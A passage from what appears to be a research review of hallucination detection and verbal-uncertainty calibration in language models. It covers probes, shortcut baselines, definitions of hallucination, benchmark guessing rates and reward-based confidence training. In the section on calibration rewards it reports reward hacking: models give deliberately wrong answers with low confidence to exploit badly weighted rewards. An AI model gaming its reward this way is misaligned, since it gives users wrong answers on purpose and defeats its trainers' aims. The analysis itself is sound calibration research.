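2. A separate text encoder called sBERT, with only 22.7 million parameters, turns each question into a vector. It has no access to Llama or its answers.
3. A small neural network learns to predict from these vectors whether Llama was right.
4. The network's AUROC on new questions is the AQE.

The encoder is too small to store many facts, so its success should reflect general features of the question, such as its topic and form. The researchers then subtract the AQE from the AUROC of a probe on Llama's own activations and attribute the difference to information about the model.

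The AQE was 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of factual questions about 31 kinds of relationship, such as a person's field of work, and between 0.67 and 0.70 on the five other sets. A predictor with no information about Llama could therefore identify its errors on ParaRel better than any detector tested by Ji and colleagues did on their three sets.

The researchers then tested on ParaRel questions whose topics didn't appear in the training data:

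| AUROC on ParaRel | Topics shared by training and test | Topics kept apart |
|---|---|---|
| sBERT, predicting errors of Llama-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Probe on Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| sBERT, predicting errors of Llama-3-70B | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Probe on Llama-3-70B | 0.90 | 0.69 |

The probes read the model's activations before it generated an answer. When the training and test questions shared topics, the 8B model's probe had an AUROC only 0.06 higher than the text encoder's. When the test questions covered new topics, both AUROCs fell sharply and the gap grew to 0.13. The probe had learned something about the model, but much of its performance on shared topics came from shortcuts.

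Subtracting the AUROCs gives only a rough estimate of that contribution, because AUROCs aren't additive. When the encoder already reaches 0.83, no probe can exceed it by more than 0.17, however much information about the model it captures. The questions in the two test sets may also differ in more than topic. The drop from 0.89 to 0.70 doesn't depend on the subtraction, though, and it shows that the probe generalized poorly to unfamiliar topics.

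A much simpler signal transferred better to new topics. Seo, Lee and Yeo told the model to answer in one word and averaged the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. For the 8B model, the AUROC was 0.69 with shared topics and 0.73 with new ones, slightly better than the probe's on new topics. Without the one-word instruction, the AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.60. They suggest that an ordinary reply often begins by repeating the subject of the question, which makes the first token easy to predict whether or not the model knows the answer.

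### What shortcuts mean for signals read from the question

A good AUROC for a signal read from the question isn't enough to show that the model has detected its own ignorance, because the signal may reflect the topic, the form of the question or a flaw in the labels. This problem affects any signal taken from the question's last token, before the answer, so it applies to the second and third meanings of the contrast.

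Ji and colleagues' probes may have the same problem. They learned from 10,000 questions per set, so they could have picked up which kinds of question Llama tends to decline or get wrong. This seems especially likely for PopQA because its questions, much like ParaRel's, cover a limited number of Wikidata relationships. Measuring the AQE on PopQA, TriviaQA and NQ-Open would show how much of the probes' success a text encoder could match.

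Other studies suggest that a model's activations can add little information beyond what is in the prompt. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), a probe predicted whether answers were correct 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best method based on features of the prompt. On questions about obscure subjects, the probe was 2.5 points less accurate. Results varied by 3 to 6 points between subsets of the data, so neither difference is reliable.

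The paper gives a reason why refusals should be easier to predict than errors. A refusal depends only on the model, so the model's activations must contain the information that leads to it, whereas the correctness of an answer also depends on facts about the world that the model might not represent. If so, a question probe should do better on sets with many refusals when refusals count as non-hallucinations. The semantic probe of Ji and colleagues fits this pattern, since its best result at the question token was on PopQA.

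*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass text through the same layers repeatedly, and tried to predict whether an answer would be correct before the model gave it. Adding the model's activations to the token probabilities improved the AUROC considerably, but only by about 0.05 when the predictor also included six features of the question. By the criteria the author had set in advance, this gain was too uncertain to show that the activations contained information beyond the question's difficulty.

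Shortcuts can still be useful when users keep asking about the same topics. A company could use a detector that recognises the hard topics to decide when to search for documents, even if a text encoder could do the same. But shortcuts are less reliable when the questions change. When Ni and colleagues moved their networks from mathematics to factual questions, the network given only the prompt became much worse calibrated, while the calibration of the one given the response hardly changed.

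Signals read after the answer can also depend on the kind of question, because the activations at that point still reflect the question. Hedging may depend on the topic too, for example if a model has learned to sound cautious about medicine. But a signal that responds to the particular answer can at least differ between two answers to questions of the same kind, while a detector that recognises only the kind of question can't distinguish them.

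## Which wrong answers does verbal uncertainty miss?

Verbal uncertainty misses every wrong answer that a model states without hedging, and these made up three-quarters of the wrong answers that Sadi and colleagues collected. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (October 2026), Kim and colleagues propose that researchers reserve the term "hallucination" for these unhedged errors and count expressions of doubt separately. They also test which of the unhedged errors existing detectors find.

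### Does a hedged wrong answer count as a hallucination?

Kim and colleagues count a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model states it with confidence, because an answer stated without doubt gives the reader no reason to check it. Many definitions require plausibility instead, but Kim and colleagues object that this excludes hardly anything, since language models write fluently almost all the time. A hedged answer such as "I'm not sure, but maybe 1954" does give the reader a reason to check, and they group such answers with refusals in a category called expressed uncertainty.

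Most researchers have used wider definitions. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Thirty-two define a hallucination as a confident error, 36 as any factual error, and most of the rest as text that departs from a supplied source. Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 first authors of such papers. Twenty-three said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

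Benchmarks often mark a wrong answer as incorrect even when it is hedged. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual recall by the firm Artificial Analysis. One question is about the heating value of coal coke, which is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader records "not attempted" only if a reply contains no answer, as in "I'm not certain of the exact value without checking a reliable source or table". Under that rule, "I'm not certain, but I think it's 28.0" is incorrect and lowers the model's score as much as "28.0" alone.

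Users don't always heed hedges either. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, researchers added hedges to exactly those turns of a collaborative task on which the model was wrong, and people's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%. In another condition, the researchers placed hedges using a measure of the model's own uncertainty, and acceptance of the errors left unhedged rose from 56% to 62%. That increase is small and may be due to chance, but it could mean that hedging some answers makes the unhedged ones look safer.

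The definition of hallucination also determines whether hedges can predict it. If only unhedged errors count, no hallucination contains a hedge. Sadi and colleagues' models hedged 11.1% of correct answers, so with hedged errors left out, treating hedging as a yes/no predictor gives an AUROC of (1 + 0 − 0.111) / 2 = 0.44. The AUROC is 0.57 when every wrong answer counts. A study can avoid the dispute by reporting refusals, hedged errors and unhedged errors separately, so that readers can combine them as they choose.

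### Asking the same question again

Kim and colleagues further divide confident errors by rewording the question and asking it again. Suppose a model says that the capital of Australia is Sydney. If any rewording produces "Canberra", they call the error a semantic illusion. The name comes from psychology, where people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark readily answer "two", although they know it was Noah. If every reply is wrong and none expresses doubt, the error is a confabulation, a clinical term for false stories that patients tell confidently to fill gaps in their memory. The two kinds can more plainly be called "recoverable" and "persistent" errors.

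| What the model replies | Label |
|---|---|
| Correct answer to the original question | No error |
| Original reply not correct, but at least one other reply correct | Recoverable error |
| No reply correct, at least one expresses doubt | Expressed doubt |
| No reply correct, none expresses doubt | Persistent error |

The researchers used 30 paraphrases of each question, three instructions that ask only for a short answer, and five output randomness settings. An AI model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked that they contained no hints. In a second version of the labelling, they added a fourth instruction telling the model to say "I don't know" if it is uncertain. Using about ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as using all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.8.

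An error counts as recoverable if the model answers even one paraphrase of the question correctly. For the typical recoverable error, Gemma answered only 17% of the paraphrases correctly and Llama 13%. Some of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since a model that keeps naming different months will eventually name the right one, so the label doesn't prove that the model has learned the fact. Some errors labeled persistent might also have proved recoverable if more paraphrases had been tried. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the persistent share as an upper limit on how often a model can't reach the correct answer.

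The labels also describe questions rather than individual replies. If a model answers the original question wrongly without expressing doubt, but declines one paraphrase and gets the rest wrong, the question is still classed under expressed doubt. If the model declines the original question but answers a paraphrase correctly, the refusal counts as a recoverable "hallucination".

"Confident" also has a broad meaning here. The paper's formal definition counts a reply as uncertain only if it is an outright refusal or states a confidence of zero, so a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 20% would count as confident. Such cases seem to have been uncommon, because the models usually gave their wrong answers high confidence and their refusals almost none. The prompt also asked for an answer and a percentage in a fixed format, which left little room for hedges such as "I think". In practice,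 the labels separate refusals from answers much more than hedged answers from plain ones. They also don't distinguish doubt about the question from doubt about the answer.

### Which errors the detectors missed

Kim and colleagues applied the labels to 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Seven of the methods rely on uncertainty estimates. The table shows the share of incorrect replies under each label, using ten paraphrases, and the average share these seven methods missed.

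| Label | Share, answer-only instructions | Share, "I don't know" allowed | Missed, answer-only | Missed, "I don't know" allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable error | 62% | 64% | 35.6% | 35.9% |
| Persistent error | 36% | 4% | 34.2% | 50.4% |
| Expressed doubt | 2% | 32% | 22.9% | 30.8% |

Allowing "I don't know" cut persistent errors from 36% to 4%, and nearly all the questions that had produced them were reclassified as expressed doubt. A question is reclassified this way if the model replies "I don't know" to even one rewording and gives no correct reply, so the drop doesn't mean that the models would have declined almost all of those questions if asked once.

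Once models could decline to answer, the detectors missed half of the persistent errors that remained. That miss rate rose because the errors that moved into expressed doubt were easier to detect than those that stayed behind. The detectors received only the original questions, so the extra instruction changed the labels but not the detectors' task. Multiplying each group's miss rate by its share gives a total of 35% missed in both versions.

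By the same arithmetic, recoverable errors make up about two-thirds of everything the detectors missed when "I don't know" was allowed, while persistent errors make up only about 6%. Persistent errors are individually the hardest to detect, but users of these two models would more often meet an undetected error that a rewording might have corrected. The 50.4% figure is imprecise because it averages seven methods whose miss rates had a standard deviation of 33.5 percentage points.

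Recoverable and persistent errors differed much more clearly in how often they were corrected. Uncertainty-based methods that attempt corrections fixed about 30% of the recoverable errors they detected and 2 to 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that supply outside knowledge fixed about 20% of the persistent errors.

The uncertainty-based detectors also gave their highest average risk scores to replies that expressed doubt (0.57 to 0.61, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for the two kinds of confident error). This improves their results in any evaluation that counts every incorrect reply as a hallucination.

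Kim and colleagues then grouped the methods by the kind of uncertainty they use. Verbal methods were the best at finding expressed doubt but the worst at finding persistent errors, which Kim and colleagues explain by noting that the text of a persistent error contains no doubt. Methods that read the model's internal states did best on persistent errors. Methods that compare repeated answers, as semantic entropy does, corrected more recoverable errors than the others.

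Both methods in the verbal group draw on internal states, whereas that explanation suits a method that reads the text. One is the linear feature for verbal uncertainty that Ji and colleagues found in the activations. The other is UQ Heads, a small trained network that reads the model's internal signals, which the paper also lists among the internal methods. Because UQ Heads belongs to both groups, the difference between the groups depends on how the linear feature compares with three other methods. The comparison included no method that counts or rates the hedges in a reply. The result gives little evidence about where a signal is best read, and it doesn't compare doubts about the question with doubts about the answer.

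### Confident errors on known facts

In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) reduce the problem of lucky guesses by using a stricter test of knowledge. They count a fact as known only if the model consistently answers direct prompts correctly. They then look for equivalent prompts that make the model get the same fact wrong. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B on questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

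To check the classification, the researchers steered the models by changing their activations, which should help only if the model contains the correct answer. Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on facts classed as known and less than 8% on facts classed as unknown. This supports the classification, but most errors on known facts remained, so it does not show that the models could recall every fact classed as known.

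Simhi and colleagues also found errors on known facts that the models made with high certainty, at rates of 9% to 43%. They measured certainty with a numerical score and a cut-off, not from the wording of the answers. These errors are a bigger problem for verbal uncertainty than the usual complaint that hedges fail to convey a model's internal doubt, because here the scores indicate little doubt to convey. Even a model whose wording matched its certainty perfectly would state these wrong answers without a hedge.

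Methods that reduced hallucinations well on average failed disproportionately on these errors. A probe trained specifically to find them outperformed the general methods by only 1 to 5%. *HACK* counts any wrong answer as a hallucination, whereas Kim and colleagues would exclude the low-certainty errors in its other categories whose wording showed doubt.

### Confidence as commitment

If a model can be certain and wrong about a fact it knows, its stated confidence may measure its readiness to stand by its answer rather than its chance of being right, as Kumaran suggests in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (June 2026). Kumaran uses the confidence a model states after answering, either as a number from 0 to 100 or as one of ten verbal classes.

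The experiment has two stages. A model answers a question and then rates its confidence, without knowing that another task will follow. Later it sees its answer again and must either commit, in which case a fictitious user receives the answer, or abstain, in which case the user receives "I don't know". Kumaran compares how well the earlier rating predicts the decision with how well it predicts correctness:

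gap = AUROC for the decision − AUROC for correctness

Suppose a model rates four answers at 90, 80, 40 and 30, and later commits to the first two. The ratings predict its decisions perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. If the answers rated 90 and 40 are the correct ones, a correct answer has the higher rating in three of the four pairs of correct and wrong answers, so the AUROC for predicting correctness is 0.75. The ratings miss the wrong answer rated 80, which the model committed to.

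Kumaran tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash, on up to four benchmarks each. The average gap was 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, benchmark, prompt and rating format. For the calibrated probabilities of the answer options, the average gap was indistinguishable from zero.

Stated confidence could predict abstention better than it predicts correctness even if it contained only evidence about correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below a cut-off, its confidence determines whether it abstains but predicts correctness less well, because the evidence is imperfect. To test this explanation, Kumaran used the option probabilities as a measure of the evidence and removed from the stated confidence everything it shared with them. In the four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC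 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

The argument depends on option probabilities being a good measure of the evidence. They seem to be a good measure for the models without reasoning, separating correct from wrong answers with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80, against 0.53 to 0.65 for the verbal classes. They are less suitable for reasoning models, whose uncertainty is spread over a long text. For those models, stated confidence predicted correctness better than option probabilities in four of seven comparisons. Three of the four benchmarks were multiple-choice, including the version of SimpleQA used, so the size of the gap may differ for open factual questions.

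Measurements inside Gemma 4 31B are consistent with the behaviour. Kumaran trained probes on the activations just after the answer, before the model had seen the request to commit or abstain. The probes predicted the model's later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94, but the correctness of its answer with an AUROC of only 0.66. Pushing the activations along a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

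A model's commitment to an answer is somewhat related to whether the answer is correct. In every combination, the models abstained more often after wrong answers than after correct ones. But the difference was sometimes as small as three percentage points, so a user who asks "how sure are you?" may mainly learn whether the model would give the same answer again.

### How often current models guess

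Leading models differ enormously in their willingness to commit. AA-Omniscience tells a model to answer only if it is confident and adds that abstaining is better than being wrong. Jackson and colleagues define the hallucination rate as

incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The formula leaves out the questions a model answers correctly, so the rate is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers wrongly. "Guessing rate" is a clearer name for it.

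The current version of the benchmark has 3,000 questions and allows no tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported guessing rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Three weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported rates of 59% for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol.

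In early December, Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort had the lowest guessing rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, at 4%, just ahead of Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 led on accuracy with 79% and had a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Fable therefore answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly, out of the 21% it failed to answer correctly, which implies a guessing rate of about 57%.

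The table's last column is the guessing rate multiplied by the share of questions not answered correctly. Figures marked "about" are calculated similarly from the published scores.

| Model and effort setting | Correct | Guessing rate | Wrong answers, share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |
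| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | about 12% |

Fable guesses more readily than Opus when it can't answer correctly, but it gives fewer wrong answers overall because it knows more. Greater knowledge also reduces wrong answers as models improve over time. In November 2025, GPT-5 answered 39% of the original question set correctly and had a guessing rate of 81%, so almost half of its replies were wrong. The current set is harder because Artificial Analysis has removed questions that most models could answer.

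On this test, refusing is a model's main way to express doubt. When Argon lacks the correct answer, it almost always declines or gives a partly correct answer, so there are few wrong answers for a hedge to flag. GPT-6.2 Astra gives a wrong answer in 59% of the cases where it lacks the correct one, despite being told to abstain. Some of those wrong answers may contain hedges, but the grader doesn't record them, so the test can't show how many a careful reader would have doubted.

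The refusals probably reflect gaps in the models' knowledge more than faults in the questions. The grader also records "not attempted" when a model asks for more context, but the program that writes the questions is designed to remove ambiguity. For example, it revised "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" to specify a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

A low guessing rate doesn't prove that a model can predict which of its answers would be wrong, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Argon may be declining some questions it could answer, as the models that Ren and colleagues tested did. Kumaran's results suggest that models of similar accuracy can differ widely in how readily they answer. On the SimpleQA questions, the four models without reasoning were right 54% to 65% of the time, but their abstention rates ranged from 9% to 72%. Effort settings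 may also affect the guessing rate, since Carbon's was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium.

Companies' own figures can be very different. Fortune (2026) compared archived versions of OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra. The early versions gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, which changed to 2% a few hours later, while the rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 12.2% to 9.4%. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for GPT-6 Astra the following month. Much of the gap between OpenAI's figures and this one probably comes from the choice of questions and the denominator, since a rate calculated only over questions the model fails will be far higher than one calculated over everything it writes.

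## How can verbal uncertainty be calibrated?

Researchers can calibrate a model's expressions of doubt to match how often its answers are correct, or to match its internal uncertainty, which they usually estimate from how much its answers vary. Liu and colleagues call the first factual calibration and the second faithful calibration, and report that the two diverge.

### Matching accuracy or matching internal uncertainty

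Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On each one, nine out of ten sampled answers agree, but only 60 of the 100 answers are correct.

| What the model states every time | Compared with its accuracy (60%) | Compared with its consistency (90%) |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm 60% sure" | Matches | 30 points too low |
| "I'm 90% sure" | 30 points too high | Matches |

Each statement meets only one of the two aims. Neither would help a user find the 40 wrong answers, because the model gives the same statement with every answer.

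Real replies show similar mismatches. Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly divided three by a half instead of a third by a half. Stating "6" without a hedge was faithful because its samples agreed, but the answer was wrong. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, which fails both aims.

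*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* gives a formula for the faithfulness of a reply with L sentences:

F = 1 − (1/L) Σ |dec(s) − conf(s)|

Here dec(s) is how decisive sentence s sounds and conf(s) is the model's internal confidence in it, both from 0 to 1. In the example above, "I'm 90% sure" scores 1 and "I'm 60% sure" scores 0.7. A simple average of F is misleadingly high for models that are rarely uncertain. If a model's internal confidence is always 0.95, it can score 0.95 by never hedging. The paper therefore also uses a measure that accounts for the level of internal confidence. If every level from 0 to 1 counts equally, a model that never hedges scores only 0.5.

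Researchers can measure faithfulness without an answer key, and it may be enough for trust. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* cites a 2026 argument by Yona and co-authors that people can trust a model with imperfect knowledge if it communicates its uncertainty honestly. But faithful wording doesn't reveal errors that the model makes consistently, so predicting wrong answers also requires factual calibration.

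### Mapping scores to probabilities

The simplest method leaves the model unchanged. Researchers collect its answers to labelled questions, group them by stated confidence or hedge phrase, and replace each confidence level or phrase with the share of answers in its group that were correct.

For example, Cacioli reports that a fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B almost always gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% after answering TriviaQA questions. The last column of the table is invented and assumes a harder question set, on which the model is right only 25% of the time but its confidence still separates right from wrong answers just as well.

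| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct, and so the mapped value | Correct on the harder set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 498 | 77% | 53% |
| 5% | 494 | 22% | 9% |

On the original answers, the map lowers the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.18 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.206 to 0.175. The ECE drops to 0 automatically because the map is derived from those same answers. AUROC stays at 0.774 because the map doesn't change how the answers are ranked.

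On the harder set, the map would predict 77% accuracy for answers that are correct 53% of the time. Its ECE would be 0.17, barely better than the 0.18 for the model's original percentages. A map depends on how hard the questions were as well as on how the model's confidence relates to its accuracy, so it has to be refitted with new labels when the questions change.

Mapping hedge phrases to numbers has the same weakness. The values that Liu, Zong and colleagues assigned to phrases such as "fairly certain" were about twice as far off on a different question set. Estimates for rare phrases are also imprecise. If a model used a phrase ten times and was right seven times, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy when using that phrase runs from about 40% to 89%.

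More elaborate maps can also transfer badly. Ni and colleagues trained a small network on the activations of a finished model to predict whether the model's answers to mathematics problems were correct. The network's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.120 on mathematics to 0.176 on factual questions.

A map also does not change the model's wording. To change what a user reads, a system would have to display the mapped probability or replace the model's phrase with one that readers associate with that probability.

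### Training on examples

Training can change how a model words its uncertainty. Ji and colleagues describe some of the early work. Mielke and co-authors (2022) aimed to reduce overconfidence through "linguistic calibration". They had people label replies as refusals, low confidence or high confidence, and trained a classifier on the labels. Band and co-authors (2024) trained models to convey in words the probability that their claims were correct. Stengel-Eskin and co-authors (2024) fine-tuned a model using feedback on whether its answers seemed correct to a listener.

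Cacioli's experiment shows that calibration training depends heavily on the choice of examples. Gemma 3 4B answered each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the target confidence for that question, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. The model then learned to give its most frequent answer with that confidence. Because the targets are based on how many answers were correct, rather than how many agreed, this trains the model for factual calibration of post-answer confidence.

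Cacioli's preregistered plan was to train only on questions where the most frequent answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn false answers. The plan failed because it left almost no examples of low confidence to train on. The AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.554 to 0.509.

In an unplanned experiment, Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, and the AUROC rose to 0.774. When Cacioli shuffled the same targets among the questions, the AUROC was 0.501, so the model hadn't merely learned a format. The gain was smaller on the multiple-choice set MMLU, from 0.535 to 0.616.

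The improvement came with a drop in accuracy on TriviaQA, from 57.2% to 49.7%. The model also learned only two confidence levels, probably because its ten answers had been all right or all wrong for 85% of the training questions.

### Rewards for honest confidence

In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. One reward for calibrated confidence is the negative Brier score, which is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being correct. If this is the only reward, a model can get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

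Damani and co-authors closed the loophole in 2025 by adding a reward for correctness. Their method is called RLCR, and its reward is

R = c − (p − c)²

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the true chance is q and the model states it honestly, the expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q². It increases with q, so the model gains by answering as well as it can.

The balance between the two terms matters, as Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, show. If the Brier term has a weight k, the expected reward becomes q − kq(1 − q):

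| True chance of being correct, stated honestly | Brier term alone | Correctness + Brier (k = 1) | Correctness + double Brier (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| 0.6 | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

With k = 2, a model with a 30% chance of being right gets more reward on average by giving an answer it knows is wrong. Tan and colleagues prove that the reward is safe only if k is at most 1. They also found models exploiting unsafe rewards on some questions, which Damani and co-authors had not clearly observed. The question sets were mathematics and HotpotQA, which supplies documents, so none of the tests were purely closed-book.

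Safe rewards can still favour understating or overstating confidence. With the RLCR reward, overstating confidence by 0.2 lowers the expected reward as much as understating it by 0.2. Tan and colleagues also tested a reward of p for a correct answer and p + ln(1 − p) for a wrong one, where p is the stated confidence. If the true chance of being correct is 0.6, stating 0.8 lowers the expected reward by 0.077, while stating 0.4 lowers it by 0.038. In their experiments, the models' errors in confidence tended to be in the direction the reward favoured. A developer who considers overconfidence the worse fault could choose a reward like the second one.

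Other papers vary what the reward applies to. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the confidence a model states in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *LoVeC* (2026) trains models to give a numerical confidence score for every statement in a long answer, and reports that this is better calibrated than comparing repeated samples and takes a twentieth of the time.

### Separate targets before and after the answer

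Finlay and colleagues apply the same idea to pre-answer and post-answer confidence, so their results concern timing. In CALIBER, the reward for each attempt is

R = c + format + [1 − (p_pre − s)²] + [1 − (p_post − c)²]

where s is the share of correct attempts at the question and "format" is 1 if the reply has the required layout. Suppose a model gets a question right in six attempts out of ten, and on one of the failures it states 0.7 beforehand and 0.2 afterwards. The confidence terms are 0.99 and 0.96. If it had repeated 0.7 after answering, the last term would have been only 0.51.

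Pre-answer confidence is hard to train because the algorithm compares attempts at the same question, which all share the target s. If the model states nearly the same confidence in every attempt, it has little to learn from, and its stated confidence collapses to a few values. Finlay and colleagues therefore trained pre-answer confidence first, for 400 of the 500 training steps of their 7-billion-parameter model.

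All the methods in the next table were trained on mathematics problems, so the factual questions test how well they transfer to another domain. CoCA-lite gives its confidence only before answering, while the other rows show confidence given after the answer. COREA-lite trains this post-answer confidence to match the share of attempts at a problem that are correct, rather than whether the particular attempt was correct.

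| Training of the 7B model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | SimpleQA ECE | SimpleQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout only | 0.276 | 0.763 | 0.720 | 0.592 |
| Correct answers only | 0.317 | 0.674 | 0.789 | 0.627 |
| RLCR | 0.161 | 0.814 | 0.546 | 0.655 |
| CoCA-lite | 0.130 | 0.606 | 0.661 | 0.557 |
| COREA-lite | 0.121 | 0.840 | 0.464 | 0.657 |
| CALIBER | 0.082 | 0.809 | 0.296 | 0.669 |

CALIBER was the best calibrated on both sets, but COREA-lite was better at ranking wrong answers on TriviaQA. CALIBER also lost much of its calibration in transfer, with its ECE rising from 0.028 on the mathematics test to 0.296 on SimpleQA, where the model got only 5% of the questions right. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average stated confidence on SimpleQA was about 35%.

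Finlay and colleagues tested whether the targets mattered by swapping them. On TriviaQA, the swap raised the ECE from 0.082 to 0.128 in the 7B model and from 0.111 to 0.256 in a 30B model. On mathematics, the 7B model was slightly better calibrated after the swap, so the benefit of matching the targets appeared mainly on unfamiliar questions.

The figures for CALIBER all describe its post-answer number, so they don't show whether its pre-answer number predicts wrong answers. CoCA-lite's results on that point are not encouraging, with an AUROC on TriviaQA of 0.61 in the 7B model and 0.50, no better than chance, in the 30B model.

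### A companion that estimates confidence

Training one model for both accuracy and confidence can make its answers less accurate. When Ni and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, RLCR left it 9.9 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training did. DCPO, which applies the confidence reward only to the tokens that state confidence, left it 5.0 points less accurate. In tests by Finlay and colleagues, however, RLCR lowered accuracy on mathematics by less than one point, but lowered the 30B model's accuracy on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA by 17 points.

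Ni and colleagues avoid the conflict by training a separate network. Their method, CoCal, saves the activations from every attempt the model makes during ordinary training, along with whether the attempt was correct. A four-layer network then takes about 15 seconds to learn to predict correctness from the activations. It adds 0.2 milliseconds per reply and does not change the model's answers.

On the five factual sets, the version that reads the finished answer had an ECE of 0.104, compared with 0.354 for RLCR and 0.483 for DCPO. A network with the same design and number of attempts, but trained only on the finished model, had an ECE of 0.176. Ni and colleagues suggest that CoCal transfers better because it also learned from the errors of earlier, weaker stages of training.

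CoCal leaves the model's words as overconfident as before, so it doesn't calibrate verbal uncertainty in the strict sense. It also needs access to the model's activations, which companies don't provide for closed models.

### Training for faithful hedges

The methods so far aim at accuracy. Other work aims at faithfulness, meaning that the wording matches the model's own uncertainty, and has mostly studied hedges on the answer. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) fine-tunes a model to hedge according to its own uncertainty without changing how likely it is to give each answer. The method needs only the model itself, with no outside source of truth, and the paper reports large gains in faithfulness without hurting task performance.

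Liu and colleagues improve faithfulness without training by prompting the model to reflect on its own uncertainty. People preferred the new replies to the originals 83% of the time. This preference doesn't show that the model hedged on the answers it got wrong, which only a comparison with an answer key could establish.

### Distilling post-answer confidence

Kale tries to get the benefit of post-answer confidence without waiting for the answer. The signals are probe scores rather than words, so this result concerns both timing and where in the model researchers read the signal. The method has three steps:

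1. The model answers a set of labelled questions, and a "teacher" probe learns to predict correctness from the activations after the answer.
2. The teacher gives each answer a probability of being correct.
3. A second predictor learns to reproduce these probabilities from activations that reflect only the question.

On new questions, only the second predictor runs. These are the averages for five open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA:

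| Factual questions | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probe before answering, trained on correctness | 0.696 | 0.161 |
| Distilled predictor, before answering | 0.731 | 0.133 |
| Probe after answering | 0.756 | 0.104 |

By these averages, distillation closed 58% of the gap in AUROC and about half of the gap in ECE. Kale gives slightly higher figures, 66% and 55%, possibly from averaging the models' individual percentages. The distilled predictor also did better than the confidence the same five models stated after answering, which had an average AUROC of 0.66.

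Distillation's advantage probably comes from better training targets, since it can't add information about an answer the predictor is never given. Suppose the model gets 70% of a certain kind of question right. For these questions, a probe trained on correctness has only ones and zeros as targets, while the distilled predictor has values such as 0.8 and 0.4, which vary less around the same average. With enough labelled questions, the two should perform about equally well.

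Kale reports that distilled predictors were better calibrated than ordinary probes when each had only 25 training examples. But the teacher had already learned from the full training set, so the distilled predictor drew indirectly on many more labels. This makes the claim that distillation needs few examples harder to judge.

Distilled predictors trained on some factual question sets also worked on new ones, but they did much worse on mathematics. They take no more computation to run than asking the model for its confidence before it answers.

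### Steering the wording from inside

Ji and colleagues change how uncertain a model sounds by steering its activations as it writes. The steering direction is the difference between the average activations for questions that drew doubtful replies and for those that drew assured ones. For steering, they combined all three question sets, counting a verbal uncertainty of at least 0.9 as doubtful and at most 0.05 as assured. Directions computed separately from each set were similar from the middle layers onward, and the TriviaQA direction also worked on the other two sets.

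When their detector flags a reply as a likely hallucination, they generate it again and add a multiple of the direction to the activations of every token. In Llama-3.1-8B, they do this at layers 15 to 31. The strength is

α = clip(SU − VU, 0, max)

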